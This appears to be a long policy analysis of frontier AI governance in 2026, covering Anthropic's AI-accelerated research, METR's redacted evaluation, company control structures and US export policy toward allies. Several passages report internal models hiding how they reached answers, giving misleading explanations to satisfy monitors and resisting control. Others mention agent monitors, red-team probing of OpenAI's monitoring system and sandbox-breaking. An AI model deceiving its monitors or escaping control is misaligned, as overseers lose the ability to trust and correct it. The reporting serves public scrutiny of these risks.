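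The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, it led by 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives its score on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers as 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A model that looks only slightly better on a general index can therefore be much better at building its successor.

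By November Anthropic had trained two more models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 shortly afterwards, and it may be one of these three under another name.

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal systems. In tests, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The systems had been difficult and at times impossible to control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether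 to continue training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

Axios's sources were anonymous, and employees who are frightened by a model are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the account in their quoted replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Public evidence also shows how capable the internal models are. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results.

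Keeping the best models internal would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it would also give each company sole use of its strongest system. Forethought described this as one of the routes to a seizure of power. Customers wouldn't be using the system, so they couldn't notice its faults, and outside researchers could test it only by invitation. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion, in which the companies would sell the new abilities through business, scientific and mathematical applications without opening the full models to the public.

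### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

The most detailed outside account of a company's internal progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR to study how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers examined internal surveys, figures on computing power and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

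METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If both estimates are right, the pace of improvement would have risen by about a fifth without that help.

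The estimate may be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company equally. But METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up in an earlier Anthropic document because it included models that the public had not seen.

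METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything in it, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could respond only by disclosing how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

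Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The worry is reasonable because a rival that learned the methods could use them the same week. But Anthropic could still show the full report to a congressional committee in private, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

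METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of how Anthropic had surveyed its staff. In November, METR found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It depends on the companies for access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

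A newer arrangement gives METR more freedom. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and about the same access as its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval and that Anthropic can redact only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. One person each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. Both companies agreed to this scrutiny voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could decline it.

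### When research needs fewer people

Anthropic measured AI's role in its own AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). In August, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and that none of it had reached AL5.

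About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked roughly 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The monitors may be choosing the right 50, but few people could tell if they were not.

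According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Executives who wanted to hide a dangerous test would then need far fewer people to agree, and could choose them more carefully. Fewer people would also be there to look for hidden loyalties in the models.

Each remaining employee might also be harder to replace, so a refusal would matter more. That is probably true while researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, as METR found they still did in October, but it would stop being true once a model could do the work of whoever refused.

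In 2026 employees were still an important source of information, and they could resign in public, which an AI agent would not do. Besides the people who spoke to Axios, the Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Who governs each company

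Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust. The seven founders control a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, and that share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can outvote all the other shareholders on these matters. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company shortly before it went public, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*.

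The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

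The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, Fortune reported in October. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups elected in different years, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it. Even if the trust's share passed to someone not committed to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules. Those rules require them to balance profit against the public good, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

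OpenAI's history shows that a board can have formal power and be unable to use it. In November 2023 its directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. OpenAI announced a restructuring in October 2025 under which a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. At the time, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation was unlikely to overrule the company. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could bring further changes.

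Governance is simpler at Google, Meta and SpaceX, where a few founders hold shares with extra votes. Their AI laboratories are parts of the companies, with no separate governing body that could overrule the founders.

| Company | Who dominates shareholder votes | Who chooses most of the board | What would end that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders: fewer than three left for 90 days. Trust: an amendment |
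| OpenAI (October 2025) | No single investor | OpenAI Foundation | A new restructuring, which state attorneys general could contest |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | Page and Brin | Selling or converting enough of their special shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | Zuckerberg | Selling or converting enough of his special shares |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, through special shares | Musk | Selling or converting enough of his special shares |

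Anthropic's arrangement spreads power more widely than Meta's or SpaceX's, because no founder can act without three others and the trust can change the board even if all seven founders object. But two of the founders are brother and sister, and the group has worked together for years. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules normally reserve those seats for independent directors, but companies controlled by one holder are exempt. The trust is therefore the more important check, but it has not yet had to show in public that it would overrule the founders.

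### Who could stop Anthropic from keeping a model to itself?

If Anthropic's executives decided to keep their next model for internal use and let only twenty senior staff use the strongest version, ordinary shareholders could not stop them. Companies do not normally put such decisions to a shareholder vote, and if Anthropic did, its founders could win.

The board could overrule the executives or dismiss Dario Amodei. If the directors did nothing, the trust could replace those it had appointed, and the new majority could act. But the trustees would first have to find out what had happened. They would probably rely on the board's safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The committee would rely on the executives, unless an employee or one of METR's researchers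 came forward.

People outside the company could do less. Customers cannot boycott a model they have not been offered. OpenAI could release an equally good model, which would end Anthropic's advantage but would not make Anthropic share its own. California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those officials could not order Anthropic to widen access. The Commerce Department could send another export letter, which would narrow access further.

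### Customers, investors and staff

Customers have real power over products on sale. Claude led the business market in November 2025 with 32 per cent, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), so competitors held about two thirds of the market. That figure is a year old, but customers were still willing to switch in 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived, as Willison (2026) notes. A company that raised its prices sharply or cut off users without warning would lose business.

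This check is weaker for the strongest models, because so few companies can build one. It also does nothing about risks that fall on people who aren't customers. A bank may be happy with a model that helps it find fraud and never ask how the AI company tested its next model.

Investors have little influence beyond selling their shares. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price on the day Axios published its report. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors or force a merger, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A company that can ignore its investors is freer to be careful if they demand faster releases, but it can also ignore them if they are right about a danger that the founders dismiss. Meta for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise child safety at its annual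 meetings, and in August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Employees have the best information of any of these groups, but many also own shares in their company. In 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with Altman, the chief executive, and pressed the board to bring him back. They might be much slower to support a pause that cut the value of their shares.

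### Courts, legislatures and political money

Courts are better at punishing harm than at preventing it. The settlement with Meta came years after the first complaints. On 12 November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen tried to prevent harm by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity, which makes it hard for the companies to call the fear absurd. But a judge would have to decide that selling a potentially catastrophic product is an unfair business practice, and then define which research to stop. Even a successful case would probably take years, including appeals.

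California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported and Amodei describes as transparency laws. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, but mostly let each company decide what counts as safe enough. Before these laws, a company could drop a promise quite easily. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safety measures before releasing a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having done everything it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the original policy "outdated". A company should not be the only judge of whether its old rules were poor, though it may well learn that one was, as Amodei says Anthropic did. California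 now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain important changes, so a similar change would at least be harder to miss.

No federal law requires a company to pass a safety test before it trains or releases a frontier model. Amodei proposed such a law in June. It would require outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Trump rejected new rules in September and called the fears behind them a hoax. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

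AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence who writes these laws. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Amodei has also promised "substantial financial backing" for his company's proposals on testing and job losses. It is healthier for the industry to be divided than united, but a member of Congress seeking re-election now has to consider AI money on both sides. People who want something neither side funds, such as a halt to development, have far less to spend.

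### Should private companies be in charge?

There is a good argument for leaving control with several private companies. They compete, so if one company refuses a user, that user can go to another, which would be impossible under a single government project. They can also refuse the government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and a state laboratory could hardly have held out for as long. Companies can act faster than a legislature, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

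The argument depends on the companies staying separate and on at least one being willing to refuse. If competition pushes all of them to cut precautions, having five companies does not give the public five chances of a careful decision. And voters can't remove a reckless executive.

Amodei himself has made many of the arguments against AI companies. In January he called them the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that they have huge data centres, the most capable models and the most expertise, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash through their products. He also warned that any restraint is very hard to impose with trillions of dollars a year at stake. In June he compared the danger to the East India Company, a private business that ruled much of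 India.

Amodei's warning is more credible because a chief executive has little to gain from telling people to distrust his own industry. But his remedies include structures like Anthropic's trust, and he would keep his job under all of them. He is more persuasive when he argues that companies and governments each need an outside check. A company's trustees cannot protect the public from the president. If the president can punish a company for refusing his demands, he cannot be trusted to decide alone when it has become too powerful.

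Many Americans share this distrust of both the companies and the government. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey came before Mythos, the Pentagon's ban and the June export order, so opinion may have changed.

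## Do America's allies share in the advantage?

People outside the United States depend on the same companies and officials as Americans, but they cannot vote for those officials. Whether they gain from an American lead depends on what they want. Britain's AI Security Institute wants to test new models before anyone can misuse them. A French hospital wants a service that keeps running. The United Arab Emirates wants chips for its data centres. Mistral may even gain when customers lose trust in its American competitors. "Western access" covers all these interests, and in 2026 the US government served some of them much better than others.

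### Who got Mythos, and when

When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, all its first users were American except the British institute, according to the Slovak site Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). By early June Anthropic had extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

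Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access only in late May, after weeks of talks. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The EU lost its new access within days of the offer, when the order of 12 June barred all foreigners, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

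Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France. Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister at the time, asked for an exemption for British people and companies. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to a copy of the article in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). If the models' safeguards were faulty, a British user could get past them as easily as a Chinese one, but so could an American, whom the order did not cover.

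Other officials were more flexible. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, at the summit's opening dinner. But when Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he allowed access for more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Allies got no access until he withdrew the order four days later. Anthropic then resumed a plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

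### One version behind

The EU had access to OpenAI's security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but had to wait until September for Anthropic's Mythos 5. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, then began testing Mythos 5 along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the French site BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, and ENISA was not getting that version, a Commission spokesperson said in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

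ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). That is about as long as America's lead over China in general capability. The lead is longer in hacking, so ENISA probably had some time to prepare before attackers could download something similar. But an ally that gets each model three months late loses much of the head start. Washington caused only part of this delay, since Anthropic and the EU also spent months arguing about the type and scope of access.

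Britain had the best access of any ally but lost it for a time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the AI Security Institute, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, Politico reported. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official who said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official's claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's work on Fable 5 in the weeks before that model's launch.

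Washington dropped the request within three weeks, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In November the institute tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Britain had the same arrangement as in June, but now knew that an informal request from the White House could end it.

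By December access to Mythos was wider than in the spring. Organisations could apply through Anthropic's verification programmes, and large business customers could use the model indirectly through a product that scans their code. American agencies still had privileged access. On 1 December the Hong Kong site unwire.hk reported in *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) that vetted security teams in the US public sector could now run Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, even for work covered by American arms-export rules.

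Some American politicians want allies to have privileged access too. In Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues for priority access. She says the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### What allies get without access

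Allies also benefit from models they can't use. Mozilla fixed flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos, and the fixes protected users in France as well as in the United States. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's early-access programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, many of them probably in software used worldwide. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organisations have fixed, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

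The benefit does not extend to software that only one country runs. Booz Allen, an American government contractor, says one of its analysts used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. A European tax office without the model would have to review its own systems the slow way, since an American company's work on a browser would not cover them.

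Allies may also benefit from American military and intelligence use of AI. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If those operations disrupt attackers who also target Europe, Europeans are safer. But Europeans have to trust the NSA's choice of targets, which they might prefer not to do during a trade dispute or a quarrel over territory with the United States.

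### What Washington offers in Pax Silica

The American government's main offer to its partners is Pax Silica, a pact that the State Department launched in late 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and shipping routes that AI depends on. By June 2026 the members included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar, the UAE and Britain, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Canada was not on the list, and France and Italy were covered only through the EU.

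On 15 November the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full. They agreed to protect technologies whose theft would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage, to protect the ports, power supplies and networks behind AI, and to set up working groups. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

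The pact's preamble mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no signatory promised to supply a model, or even to give warning before withdrawing one. The firm commitments concern what partners will protect. Under the pact, Washington also plans to speed up processing of members' AI-related cargo passing through Panama. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States aims to open the "full stack" of AI technology, from chips to applications, to trusted partners.

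In return, Washington wants partners to keep sensitive technology from US rivals. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists coordinated export controls and investment screening among the planned next steps. Washington also wants partners to regulate AI lightly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that about three dozen countries signed a separate declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI rules. The EU has tried to keep its rules out of the bargain, with a Commission spokesperson telling Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

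Signing the San Francisco Declaration makes a country a trusted partner but does not protect it from American controls. Singapore signed on the same Sunday that the Commerce Department announced its new chip rule, which tightens controls on Singapore as a suspected smuggling route.

### An export package with conditions

The second offer is the American AI Exports Program, which sells foreign customers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, explains the terms. Groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from American-owned companies. No package may include a Chinese open-weight model. Approved groups can get government financing, easier export licences and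 diplomatic help finding customers.

A foreign company can lead part of a package only by exception, and only in its own country. Mistral could in principle supply a model running on American chips for a package sold in France. It could not do the same in Germany or Brazil, so the exception would do little to help it become a global competitor.

The department had received 78 applications by July. Officials said this exceeded expectations, but former officials told Politico it was far below them. It is unclear how much difference the programme will make, since American AI companies were already selling abroad. It could also conflict with the chip rule. GPPi expects the programme to concentrate on large markets where Chinese companies are strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The chip rule now requires licences for Brazil and Indonesia, so officials may end up both promoting and restricting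 chip sales to those countries. Or they may use the licences as a reward for buying the American package. GPPi warns of a similar arrangement, in which countries get access to restricted technology in exchange for buying American throughout.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists stronger ties with allies alongside "technological dominance" among the administration's aims. But Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the June order badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

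### How dependence becomes leverage

A supplier has leverage over a customer if it can impose a loss that the customer cannot quickly avoid. American officials can impose such a loss quickly. On 12 June they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, Fable 5. They issued a 90-minute ultimatum at 1 pm and sent a letter at about 5:30 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

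How much a country would lose if it were cut off from American AI depends on its next-best option. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off would cost a country €10 billion, and that Washington threatens one unless the country changes a digital tax, which would cost it €2 billion. The country should give in if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of €10 billion is €2 billion. If it has a weaker model ready, so that a cut-off would cost only €4 billion, it should give in only if it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. A fallback can therefore be useful even if it is much worse than the American model.

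Losing access to the newest American models would matter little for most office work, since people could switch to an older or Chinese model. It would matter more for security. The Economist's article in The Straits Times points out that if an attacker has a slightly newer model than the defender, finding one extra flaw may be enough to get in. Losing access to computing power would hurt for longer than losing a model. Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in a few months, but a data centre takes years to build, and the United States has perhaps 15 times as much compute as Europe.

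A cut-off also hurts the supplier. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is outside the United States. The June order also affected foreign researchers in American laboratories, and the Indian newspaper Mint notes that America built its lead partly on foreign talent. The loss of trust may do more harm than the loss of sales. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly told the G7 that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. Companies can also lose trust through their own actions. The day before the order, Anthropic apologised for having made Fable 5 secretly limit its answers to users it suspected of copying the model. Customers might not notice hidden limits like these, though they would notice a cut-off at once.

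A threat is credible if carrying it out would harm the supplier less than backing down. A threat to cut off all of Europe for good is not very credible, because American companies need the revenue and Europeans would start replacing them. Cutting off one medium-sized country would do the supplier much less harm, and delaying access would do even less. ENISA's long wait did the American government almost no harm, and officials never had to admit to a threat. Allies should probably worry more about late access, unexplained licence reviews and places on a partner list than about being cut off.

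The events of June are weak evidence that Washington intends to use AI to coerce its allies, because Washington attached no demand to the order. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that the order opened an era of turning American AI into a weapon against traditional allies. He may be right about the future, but the order looked more like a hurried response to a security report. It did show that officials would accept harm to allies as a side effect. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht says no country, including China, is close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration hesitate.

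### The bomb, the cipher and the fighter

American governments have kept technology from their allies before. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Britain expected to keep sharing the results. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the cooperation. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons technology with it again.

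Britain regained access to American nuclear technology by proving that it no longer needed help. A European government that tried to do the same by building its own frontier model would have to repeat the achievement every year, because a model that matched the Americans in 2027 would be out of date in 2028, whereas the technology Britain mastered would stay useful for decades. AI also has civilian customers, such as hospitals, which atomic bombs did not, so American companies lose business when AI is withheld.

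In the 1990s American companies could freely export encryption software only if it used short keys, which a well-equipped attacker could break. Foreigners wrote their own strong encryption, and the government dropped most of the controls by 2000. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers, including American ones, into using the old export-grade keys. A deliberately weakened AI model for foreigners might similarly harm Americans if it left flaws in software they also use.

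The comparison with encryption fits open-weight models well, because nobody can recall a downloaded file, but it fits hosted models badly. A programmer could print an encryption method in a book, whereas a frontier model needs a billion-dollar cluster to train, and its owner never has to hand over the weights. Controls on hosted AI could therefore last much longer than the controls on encryption did.

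The F-22 fighter is the precedent for giving allies the second-best version. American law has barred its export since the late 1990s, and allies such as Japan bought the F-35 instead. The ban also had costs for the United States, which stopped production after fewer than 200 F-22s. Foreign orders might have kept the factory open and made each aircraft cheaper. Washington can also use access to the second-best version as leverage. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and it might similarly exclude an ally from American AI for building its public services on Chinese models.

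But an ally that receives a fighter could study it or lose it. An American company that hosts its best model can give allies access with less risk of losing the model, but it can also cut them off overnight. An ally that buys an F-35 at least has the aircraft in its own hangar. And unlike the F-22, which does only one job, a model that writes attack code can also summarise contracts, so officials who restrict it for military reasons also restrict many other uses.

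### Asking for a guarantee

Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not build the most capable AI themselves. Their simplest option is to ask for guaranteed access, but the EU asked and did not get it. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, asked for less. He told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls so that they all apply similar standards, instead of having American rules imposed on them.

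A full treaty would need the support of two thirds of the US Senate, and a president could withdraw from a lesser agreement. Either would still make it more embarrassing for the US to cut off its allies, and would give companies something to cite if officials pressed them to do it. A promise of 60 days' notice for hospitals and utilities might be more useful than a broad right of access, because it would give them time to switch to alternatives and would be a small concession for Washington. Officials would presumably insist on an exception for emergencies, and they described the June order as an emergency measure.

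A country can also host data centres for American AI. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training data centres, according to Head Topics. This would give both sides something to lose in a dispute, but Australia would not gain the right to use the models Anthropic trained there.

### Keeping a Chinese model in reserve

Chinese open-weight models are the cheapest protection for allies if the United States cuts off their access to American AI. Leicht told Axios that these models would make an attractive back-up for some uses, with relatively little risk. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a government could store a copy for almost nothing.

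The hard part is running the fallback model, because a health service would need chips, which are mostly American, and staff who knew the model. A copy that sat unused until an emergency would probably fail on the first day, so using it for some routine work all year would be wiser. Governments would also have to check it for hidden behaviour and political bias. In July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at finding software flaws, so it would be least helpful for that work, which is also where losing Mythos would do the most harm.

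Washington may also make it harder for allies to use Chinese open models. Its exports programme excludes them, and GPPi expects American officials to try to persuade or coerce other countries to avoid them, as they did with Chinese 5G equipment. Keeping a Chinese model as a quiet back-up would attract less pressure than building a national system on one.

### Building together

Europe is spending more on its own AI. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and another €400 million in September 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). At a summit in Paris in early December, ASML, Mistral and six other companies, including Airbus, BMW and Siemens, promised to work together on chip design, computing capacity and industrial AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms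 back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said there that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

The French presidency estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy by 2030–2035, though it hosted the summit and so has an interest in a high figure. Most of the projects apply AI to cars and aircraft rather than try to match Claude or GPT. This may be sensible. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries grow rich by spreading a technology through their economies, better industrial AI could be worth more to Germany than a model with a record benchmark score, though it would not give ENISA a substitute for Mythos.

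Europe is far behind the United States in the scale of its AI hardware. IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026) describes an €8 billion data centre that the Dutch company Nebius plans in Béthune, in northern France. Its planned 240 megawatts would power one normal frontier cluster, and perhaps part of a second. American companies own several such clusters each and are building more. A French processor and a Dutch AI chip will share a server, which makes Europe less dependent in one respect, but building competitive chips in large numbers would take far longer than combining these two.

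Pooling their money would help allies, which is why The Economist urges Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to combine their efforts, but each government wants the factory at home. Most middle powers could sensibly aim for a good model that they can run themselves at any time, and early access to the best American one. Trying to replace American AI completely would cost much more and might still fail.

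### Bargaining with machines, minerals and energy

Middle powers also own things that American AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. Withholding them would hurt American AI only slowly, because existing data centres would keep running, and it would be very costly to the country that did it. ASML earns only about 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe, so it would be refusing nearly all its customers. Its best machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a claim to regulate them.

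In 2026 the pressure came mostly from the United States. Congress was adding the MATCH Act, which would further restrict ASML's sales and repairs in China, to its annual defence bill. The Dutch and French governments strongly opposed the act, but they might get more from bargaining over it than from threatening an embargo. The United States wants Dutch cooperation against China, and the Netherlands could ask in exchange for a written assurance about access to American models. It would have more bargaining power if Japan, South Korea and Taiwan asked for the same thing at the same time, but Pax Silica lets Washington settle terms with partners before they have agreed among themselves.

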